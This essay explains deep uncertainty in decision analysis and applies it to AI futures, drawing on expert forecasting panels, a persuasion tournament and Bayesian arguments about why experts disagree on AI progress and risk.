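# Deep uncertainty about AI futures and the search for a shared way to reason about it

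## What deep uncertainty is, and why AI is a case of it

Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. Policy analysts took up the term in the early 2000s for problems such as climate change, where governments have to act decades before anyone can check a forecast. Artificial intelligence (AI) presents a similar problem because companies and governments are making decisions whose results depend on what AI will do over the next ten or twenty years, and the people who study it disagree widely about that.

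Analysts have developed a family of methods for such problems, called decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU). In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues that these methods can repair broken conversations between experts, decision makers and the public. *Rebooting AI Governance*, a forum post, argues for applying them to AI.

### Risk and uncertainty

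The idea goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who wanted to explain where business profits come from. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) observed that a firm that knows the odds of its losses can treat them as a cost. It spreads them over many ventures, as an insurer does with fires, and includes them in its prices. Profit, the gap between cost and selling price, must therefore come from changes whose odds nobody could work out beforehand.

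Knight used the word "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for cases where they don't. Throwing a die involves risk because anyone can calculate the chance of a six. Fire does too, because although no one can calculate the chance that a particular building will burn down, an insurer can get a usable rate by counting fires among many similar buildings. A manufacturer who is thinking of enlarging a factory faces uncertainty. The chance of success can't be calculated, and the decision is so nearly unique that there are too few similar cases to count, so the manufacturer falls back on an estimate.

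The line between them is less sharp than the two words suggest. Nothing is absolutely unique, so with a loose enough idea of similarity one can always find a class to count. One could ask what share of all factory extensions succeed, though Knight doubted that anyone would act on the answer. Nor does uncertainty stop people from using numbers. Knight's manufacturer forms an estimate and then a second judgment of how far to trust it. What the manufacturer lacks is a record of like cases to check either of them against. (Whether a rational person must always have a probability in mind is a separate dispute.)

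### Models, probabilities and values

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research organisation RAND, gave deep uncertainty its standard definition. They took the phrase from a 2001 talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow and supplied the precise meaning themselves. Uncertainty is deep, in their sense, when there is at least one item on this list that analysts do not know or that the people sharing the decision cannot agree on:

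- the models that describe how the parts of a system interact
- the probabilities to put on the important variables in those models
- how to value the possible outcomes

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a current introduction to the field, keeps all three but replaces "analysts" with "experts or stakeholders".

The list follows from what a conventional decision analysis needs. Such an analysis scores each action *a* by its expected value:

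V(a) = Σ p(s) × u(f(a, s))

The sum runs over the possible states of the world, *s*. The model *f* gives the outcome of the action in each state, *p* is the probability of that state, and *u* is the value of the outcome. If the parties disagree on any one of these, they no longer have a common score for the action.

Suppose a town can build a flood wall for £10 million, and one great flood would do £100 million of damage without the wall and none with it. The wall is worth building if the chance of that flood is above 10%. Two hydrologists who put the chance at 5% and 15% will disagree about whether to build it because they disagree about a probability. Now suppose both accept 15%, but one thinks the wall would stop only half the damage. By that estimate the wall saves an expected £7.5 million and isn't worth building, so the two disagree about the model. Finally, suppose they agree that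 the chance is 15% and that the wall would stop all the damage, but a resident objects that it would destroy a meadow worth another £10 million to the town. The full cost is then £20 million against an expected saving of £15 million. The resident and the hydrologists disagree about values, and more measurements of the river would not settle that.

Lempert and colleagues saw two ways conventional analysis can fail under these conditions. If several people share the decision and cannot agree on assumptions, the process may stop. If they do agree, the analysis will recommend a policy suited to those assumptions, and that policy may fail if the assumptions turn out to be wrong.

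*Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* defines deep uncertainty slightly differently, including the boundaries of the system among the things that parties may not agree on. This matters for AI because one analyst may model the software alone, while another also models the firms, laws and rival states around it.

### Degrees of uncertainty

Not all uncertainty is deep. *Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia article by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, sets out five levels of uncertainty between complete certainty and total ignorance. The levels describe how much people know about the future world, the model of the system, the outcomes, and the weight each party gives those outcomes. A scenario, both in this scheme and below, is a coherent account of one plausible future.

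| Level | Name | What people can do | Typical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clear enough future | Admit some doubt without measuring it | Small changes to a model's inputs, to see what moves |
| 2 | Alternate futures with probabilities | Describe the doubt in statistical terms | A forecast with a confidence interval |
| 3 | Alternate futures with ranking | Order the futures by likelihood, without numbers | Three scenarios for air travel, from three assumptions about economic growth |
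| 4 | Multiplicity of futures | List plausible futures but not rank them | Analysts struggle to choose models, probabilities or values |
| 5 | Unknown future | Recognise that they do not know | A shock outside most expectations, such as the global recession of 2009 |

Deep uncertainty begins at Level 4, which Walker and colleagues describe in the words of the 2003 definition. A problem can be at Level 4 because nobody understands the mechanism well enough, or because the decision makers reject one another's rankings. More research does not always lower the level, because new knowledge about a complex process can expose uncertainties that people had missed or understated.

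The scale has a weakness, which its creators acknowledge. How uncertain a problem is depends partly on how satisfied people are with what they know, so two analysts can put the same question at different levels. A forecaster who publishes a probability curve for the arrival of human-level AI treats the question as Level 2, while a colleague who thinks the curve has no solid basis will put it at Level 4.

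### A die, a river and AI in 2035

The die is a Level 2 case. Players agree on how it works and on the odds, and they measure the stakes in money. Someone may suspect the die is loaded, which is a dispute about the model, but a few thousand throws will settle it.

A river in a stable climate resembles Knight's buildings, because engineers can count past floods and work out how high a wall has to be. In a changing climate that count is less reliable, since the floods of 2080 may not belong in the same class as those of 1980, and hydrologists have to use a chain of models instead. *Evolution of flood generating processes under climate change in France* (Tramblay, Thirel and colleagues, 2025) did this for 3,727 river basins. It used two scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions and eleven pairings of a global with a regional climate model, corrected the results for bias, and fed them into a model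 that turns rain and snow into river flow. Among more than ten million simulated floods, it found a rising trend only in the north of the country, and the models' agreement on that trend rarely exceeded 60%. Projection is difficult partly because heavier rain makes floods larger while drier soil makes them smaller, and the balance varies from place to place. The river model's estimates of past twenty-year floods were off by about 20% on average. It is harder to say whether the model will do as well at temperatures outside the record, and nobody can derive the emissions scenarios from physics, since they depend on what societies choose to do.

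Planners in England still have to approve buildings. The government's guidance, *Flood risk assessments*, sets how much extra river flow they should allow for, using the 50th, 70th and 95th percentiles of the projections. Most development has to cope with the 50th percentile, and essential infrastructure with the 70th. The differences between percentiles can be large. In West Cornwall and the Fal, the 95th percentile for the 2080s is an increase of 105%, according to *Peak river flow climate change allowances by management catchment* (2021).

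These percentiles describe the spread of the projections, although they look like Level 2 probabilities. If 5% of the projections lie above a line, the real river has a 5% chance of crossing it only if the set of models represents the real possibilities in the right proportions. Besides using the percentiles, the guidance says that developers of the largest projects may have to test their plans against a "credible maximum" scenario, which has no probability attached. For the sea, this scenario is a rise of 1.9 metres by 2100. The guidance also suggests setting buildings back from a river so that the defences can be improved later if necessary.

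So the river is only partly a case of deep uncertainty. People disagree about probabilities and about some links in the model, but they agree on the physics of water, they have long records to test against, and almost everyone wants to avoid a flood. People have much less common ground on AI in 2035.

### What people dispute about AI

In December 2026, the strongest AI systems work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. More than a billion people use AI, and at the leading laboratories it writes most of the code and does a growing share of the research. Developers still have imperfect methods for monitoring these systems and making them do what they are intended to do.

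The future of AI depends on several open questions, including how fast capabilities will grow. Much of the debate about this concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all human cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasts, found that predicted dates have moved earlier and that the gap between optimists and pessimists has narrowed. Some heads of leading laboratories expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The review also found that reasonable experts disagree for substantive reasons and may continue to disagree until events settle the matter.

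Another uncertainty is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. AI already does some of this research, so the dispute is mainly about how large the effect will be. Each generation might speed up the next, compressing decades of progress into a few years, or the need for computing power and lengthy experiments might slow the process.

It is also uncertain how quickly AI will diffuse, or spread into everyday use by people, firms and governments. A system that can do an accountant's work changes little until firms trust it, regulators allow it and offices reorganize their work around it. Some people expect diffusion to take a few years, and others expect it to take several decades.

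People also disagree about whether humans will still be able to correct, restrain or switch off AI systems more capable than they are. The answer depends partly on the other questions, because fast self-improvement would leave less time to find and fix faults and less time for institutions to adapt.

All of these are disputes about how the system works, so AI meets the first part of the definition. It also meets the part about probabilities, because there are no earlier AI transitions to count and the result will depend on how firms and governments respond to one another. Walker and colleagues, following the policy analyst Edward Quade, treat such strategic behaviour as a source of real uncertainty that statistics do not capture. People also disagree about values. Two ministers who accept the same forecast may still differ over how long a delay in new medicines is acceptable in exchange for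 a smaller chance of catastrophe.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes critical uncertainties in both the near and long-term future of AI, and adds that "anyone who says otherwise is probably trying to sell you something." That is a little too sweeping. How next year's models will score on a familiar test may well be a Level 2 question, and the narrowing range of AGI forecasts is some evidence that the date of AGI is becoming easier to predict. But people who agree on the date can still hold opposite views about diffusion and control, which matter at least as much to a government planning for 2035.

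### Ignorance, vagueness and rival certainties

Deep uncertainty differs from plain ignorance, which Knight illustrated with an urn of red and black balls. One man knows only that the urn holds both colours and would have to bet at even odds, while another knows that there are three red balls to each black one. The first man can end his ignorance by counting the balls. Nobody has an equivalent count for AI in 2035, even though people know a great deal about the technology, including how much computing power and money go into it.

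Vague terms can also produce what looks like deep uncertainty. RAND's newsletter item *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. A system that does nearly all human cognitive work might arrive years before one that does all of it. Two forecasters who predict AGI in 2030 and 2040 may therefore expect the same course of events but define AGI differently. Agreeing on a definition removes that kind of disagreement, and only the disagreement that remains may reflect deep uncertainty.

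Disagreement between people who are each certain is the hardest case to classify. One adviser might be sure that humans will lose control of AI by 2035, while another is equally sure that they will not. Each has a credence, a degree of belief stated as a probability, close to one or zero, and each could do the expected-value calculation alone. But the minister who has to listen to both has no agreed model. Because the definition includes things that the parties "cannot agree on", it counts the minister's decision as deeply uncertain even though neither adviser is in doubt.

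Taken literally, this wording makes any decision deeply uncertain if even one person unreasonably refuses to agree, because it doesn't specify whose dissent counts. A sensible reading must also require each side to have reasons that the other cannot dismiss with the evidence at hand. The dispute about AI seems to meet this requirement, because the 2026 review of forecasts found substantive grounds on more than one side.

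## How far expert forecasts about AI differ

The fullest measurements of this disagreement come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey begun in June 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction. LEAP asks the same people for numerical forecasts roughly every month, so researchers can measure how far apart the experts' forecasts are and whether they are moving closer together.

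### The panel and its questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, or waves. The 339 experts who took part were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The organisers looked for people a government would probably consult, such as highly cited academics and staff of the companies that build the leading models. They also recruited about 1,400 members of the US public and 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

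The experts who responded differed somewhat from those invited. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of invited experts but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, made up 14% of invited experts and 28% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to restore the original proportions, and the main results barely changed, but weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded.

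Each wave has five or six questions. For some, experts give the probability that an event will happen by a given date. For others, they forecast a quantity, such as the share of US working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. They give a median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and 25th and 75th percentiles. Every forecasting question comes with background data and a rule for settling it, and the organisers pay prizes for accuracy. Panelists also explain their answers in writing.

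### Doubt within experts and disagreement between them

A wide range of forecasts can arise in two ways. Each expert may be unsure, or each may be fairly sure of something different. Murphy and colleagues separated the two by turning each expert's three figures into a full probability distribution, pooling the distributions, and splitting the variance of the result:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

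Suppose there are only two experts. One expects AI to assist 10% of working hours and the other expects 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average variance of their individual forecasts is 10², or 100. Their means are each 10 points from the overall mean of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. The experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them therefore each account for half of the total variance.

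The real panel looks much like this. Across all the questions on which experts could express their uncertainty, individual experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. So on a question with the average split, if every expert adopted the same central forecast but remained as uncertain as before, the pooled range would still be about 70% as wide.

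On working hours, the median expert forecast for 2030 was 18%. A quarter of the experts gave 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more. The typical expert's own range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, was almost as wide, at 9% to 28%. These raw figures are a useful check on the variance split, which depends on an assumed shape for each expert's distribution. Disagreement accounted for more of the variation in longer-range forecasts, rising from 35% for the end of 2025 to 47% for 2030.

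An expert's profession explains little of the variation in forecasts. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Individual experts, however, disagreed sharply. One wrote of a "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the survey's scenario of rapid progress "unhinged".

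### What changed in nine months

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, repeated a question from the first wave, so it shows how much people's views had changed. The organisers asked how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ranking devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10.

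In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of ranking at level 8, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10. That leaves about 30% for AI ranking no higher than credit cards. So the average expert takes seriously that AI could be just another convenience or could matter as much as farming.

Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. Most individuals (74%) stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% raised their rating and 11% lowered it by more than one point.

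One point is a wide margin, since it separates credit cards from electricity on the scale. Forecasts did shift within that margin, and the share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. But about a tenth of the panel ended the period expecting much less than before, even though AI had progressed quickly.

In the same wave, the organisers asked about AGI, which they defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert's central date is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier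 and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a central date of 2047.

The dates apply only if the event happens at all, so the chance of it happening by each date is lower than it looks. Someone who held exactly these median views would put the chance of agreed AGI at 20% by 2039 (80% × 25%) and 40% by 2050. The 26 years between the quartiles measure a typical expert's uncertainty rather than disagreement among experts. The laboratory heads who expect human-level AI by 2029 are well outside that range, though looser definitions may explain some of the gap.

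### Forecasts of harm

In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the organisers asked about harm on two scales. The smaller was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, compared with 70% for the median superforecaster and 35% for the median member of the public.

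The larger event was a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. For this event, the organisers asked for one forecast assuming that AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains an assistant to human workers, and another assuming that progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe (median expert) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
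|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people who both accept this table can still disagree widely about risk if one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress. Differing expectations about speed explain only part of the disagreement, however. Panelists who agreed that faster progress is more dangerous still disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

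Even in the slow world, the median expert's estimate for 2100 was 2%, which is high for an event of that size. In the rapid world, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

### Agreement on growth, disagreement about why

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used the same method to find the sources of disagreement about the economy. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Respondents first forecast the US economy without assuming a particular pace of AI progress. They then gave the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast the economy again for each case.

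The median outright forecast in every group was a modest 2.5% annual economic growth, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Yet the average economist also gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, and the rapid scenario is extreme, with AI systems doing years of research in months or days.

If AI progress is rapid, economists expect growth to reach 3.5% by 2050 and the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55%. These are large changes, but both figures have precedents in American history. The economists' forecasts vary much more under this scenario than when no scenario is assumed.

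Experts can give the same forecast and still have that spread in their views. In a hypothetical case, two economists both expect 2% growth without rapid AI progress. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and thinks it would bring 7% growth, while the other gives it a 50% chance but thinks it would bring only 3%. Both forecast 2.5% growth overall, but the first expects rapid progress to cause an economic upheaval and the second expects it to bring a decade of slightly faster growth.

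Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run concerns what highly capable AI would do to the economy rather than how soon it will arrive. In the expected-value formula, the experts differ more over the model, *f*, than over the probability, *p*, of each state of AI. Published research differs just as much. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity after AGI could grow by more than 18% a year.

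LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, gives some idea of how unsure individual experts are about economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert forecast 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

### A forecast of votes reported as a probability

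The meaning of each of these figures depends on the exact question asked. LEAP's first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In their first release of the results, in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. But the question had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

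A panelist's forecast of the share of votes for "rapid" doesn't give the probability that "rapid" will get the most votes. Suppose one panelist is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030. That panelist answers 23% but sees almost no chance that "rapid" will get the most votes. A second panelist sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. If this panelist reports the average, the answer is also 23%. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which of these beliefs a respondent held.

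Readers soon pointed out the mismatch, and the institute corrected the wording to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This finding is weaker than the original, and it can't be compared directly with a laboratory head's prediction of when powerful AI will arrive.

The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids that fault because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree. But experts are still forecasting agreement, so one who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045.

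The answer to even a simple question about events can depend on a detail of its wording. In Wave 9, experts forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count because the models had already been released.

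### Scoring a surprise in mathematics

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave 10% or less and another quarter gave at least 50%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

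On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was one of the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two organisations responsible for Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

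The logarithmic scoring rule measures how badly this reflects on an expert who had said 10%. It gives a penalty of −log₂(*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The rule rewards honesty, because someone whose real credence is 10% expects a smaller penalty from reporting 10% than from reporting any other number.

| Forecast | Penalty if the answer is yes | Penalty if the answer is no |
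|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.64 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 20% | 2.32 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the proof counts as a yes, the 10% forecaster does much worse than the 50% forecaster. But the proof may not count by 2027. LEAP's rule requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution has been found, and a panel of five mathematicians must judge whether the AI's part was original, important and probably indispensable. The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

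The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". It also said that the work of reaching rigorous human understanding still lies ahead, and it defended the "unhurried" pace of the institute's evaluation. If LEAP's organisers wait for the prize conditions to be met, the answer for 2027 will be no, and 10% will have been a much better forecast than 50%.

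Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had read those conditions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gave 2% for 2027 because of the two-year wait, but 40% for 2030, twice the experts' median. A generous ruling on 2027 would therefore give him one of the heaviest penalties, even though he had expected more of AI than most of the panel.

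If we ignore the ruling and assume the answer is yes, anyone's relative trust in the two forecasts should shift by a factor of five towards the 50% forecast, because the event was five times as likely on that forecast as on the 10% one. An observer who trusted both equally should now favour the higher forecast by five to one. One who had good reason to trust the lower forecast ten times as much should still favour it, by two to one.

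The event also doesn't show that 10% was wrong, since one in ten such events should happen. Over ten independent questions with one yes and nine noes, someone who always says 10% gets a total penalty of 4.7, compared with 10 for someone who always says 50%. Three noes are enough to erase the advantage that the 50% forecaster gains from a single yes.

The proof is more informative about the reasons people gave. Some people with low forecasts had argued that current AI cannot do creative mathematics at this level, and the proof is strong evidence against that argument. Others had pointed to the two-year wait, and the proof doesn't affect their argument. Many people with high forecasts had relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems. The press later took this to be the Navier–Stokes equation, which describes the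 motion of fluids. The Riemann proof came from a different company and settled a different problem, but their reason may have been sound too, since claims that someone had settled Navier–Stokes followed in September 2026.

Ranking forecasters requires a longer record. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, for instance, compared experts and superforecasters on 38 settled questions and found them about equally accurate. LEAP's early results do show that experts underestimated AI's technical performance more than once. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that a model reached that score soon after the survey closed, although on a set of only fifteen problems. In spring 2026, the median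 expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model had reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

These misses are all in the same direction, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation. They are not fully independent, though, because one unexpectedly fast year of progress could have caused all of them. They also concern what AI can do in mathematics and programming, so they don't test forecasts of how capable AI would affect the economy, where Karger and colleagues found most of the disagreement.

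## Why argument and evidence have not closed the gap

People who disagree about AI have had years to read one another's arguments, and many have seen one another's numbers. A theorem from game theory makes it surprising that they still disagree. A person's prior is their credence before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and their posterior is their credence afterwards. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior if their posteriors are common knowledge, which means that both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

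### What the theorem assumes

Suppose the balls in an urn are either two-thirds red and one-third black or the reverse. Ann and Bob both begin by giving each mixture a 50% chance. Each privately draws a ball and puts it back. Ann draws a red ball, so she raises her credence that the urn is mostly red to two-thirds. Bob draws a black one and lowers his to one-third. When they tell each other their new credences, each can work out what the other drew. One red ball and one black ball cancel out, so both return to 50%.

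In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, excerpted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". By this logic, if a sceptic and a well-informed colleague who fears an AI catastrophe learn each other's opinions, the sceptic should become more worried and the colleague less worried until they agree, even if neither describes any evidence.

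The argument depends on several assumptions, and debates about AI don't satisfy all of them. One assumption is that Ann and Bob have the same event in mind, but two people discussing AI may mean different things by "AGI" or "catastrophe". Game theorists have argued that people who interpret a statement differently can agree to disagree even if they share a prior.

Ann and Bob also follow Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a credence given evidence, and each trusts the other to follow it. Ann would learn nothing from Bob's figure if she thought he had picked it at random. People on each side of the AI debate often think the other side reasons badly, so they learn little from its forecasts.

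Common knowledge is less of an obstacle. Full common knowledge requires an endless series of "she knows that I know", which no real conversation completes, but theorists have shown that people who come close enough to it must also nearly agree. Forecasters who post their numbers on a shared website are probably close enough.

The common prior assumption fails most seriously. Ann and Bob could base their prior on how someone filled the urn, but forecasters have nothing similar for the chance that AI ends badly. They would also have to agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if AI were dangerous and if it were safe. Some economists defend the assumption, which they call the Harsanyi doctrine, by arguing that rational people can differ only because they have different information. Others infer from the theorem that people probably don't share priors, since they plainly do disagree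 in public.

### When both sides accept the evidence

Without a common prior, two people can see the same evidence, agree on its strength and still disagree. Bayes's rule is easiest to apply in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Ann gives a claim a prior of 50% and Bob gives it 1%. Both then see evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten, meaning the evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Ann's odds go from 1:1 to 10:1, which is a credence of 91%. Bob's go from 1:99 to 10:99, or 9%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 49 percentage points to 82.

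| Independent pieces of evidence, each ten times likelier if the claim is true | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% |
| One | 91% | 9% |
| Two | 99% | 50% |
| Three | 99.9% | 91% |

Ann's odds remain 99 times Bob's however much evidence arrives. Their percentages eventually converge, but Bob needs three pieces of evidence to reach the percentage Ann reached after one. Evidence about the long-run effects of AI is rarely this strong, and people often disagree about which conclusion it supports.

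### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute used its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, to test how far argument could reduce disagreement. Over four stages of forecasting and discussion, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity including AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

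The groups converged very little. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The superforecasters also had a dozen other subjects to consider, and some readers suspected that they had never properly considered the arguments about AI.

The tournament offered another way to settle the matter, because if one group proved better at forecasting the near future, everyone might reasonably trust it more about 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...*, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from chance. Members of the public did far worse than both. However,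 the experts did clearly better on four measures of AI progress.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

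Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI if the results were independent. But like the misses in LEAP, the results probably share a cause. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of only two to four.

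The superforecasters were less wrong than the experts about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. Expecting slow change seems to have made the superforecasters less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen. Individuals in both groups did no better than a simple algorithm that assumed no change.

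The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero, so the more accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about 2100. The questions resolved so far range from bioweapons to solar power, and a longer test with only AI questions could still produce a different result. For now, a government that wants to defer to the better forecasters can't use this record to choose between high and low estimates of the risk.

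### Eight weeks of argument

The institute followed the tournament with a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) call it an adversarial collaboration, a method in which opponents learn to state each other's case fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence should change each side's views. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

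The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who in the earlier tournament had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. They also recruited eleven people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours taking part and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent in which they summarised each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on the risks and questioned outside specialists.

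The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Converted to odds, the concerned group's median was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

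Little of even this modest movement came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress. The study happened to begin just after OpenAI released GPT-4, which led many politicians to take AI seriously for the first time.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a survey at the end, the concerned participants correctly reported the sceptics' view that killing everyone is very hard and that extinction would require many unprecedented steps. The sceptics correctly reported the concerned group's view that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that competition gives companies reasons to hurry. People can repeat an argument without understanding why others find it convincing,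 and eight weeks may be too short to gain that understanding. But these participants had far more contact with the other side than most people in the public debate ever will.

### How much the cruxes would settle

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a party's view on the main dispute. The researchers wanted cruxes that events would settle by 2030. They chose 33 of about 250 ideas for quick forecasts and four for longer study. For each, participants gave the chance of the event and their credence in an existential catastrophe if the event happened. The researchers then calculated each person's implied credence in a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

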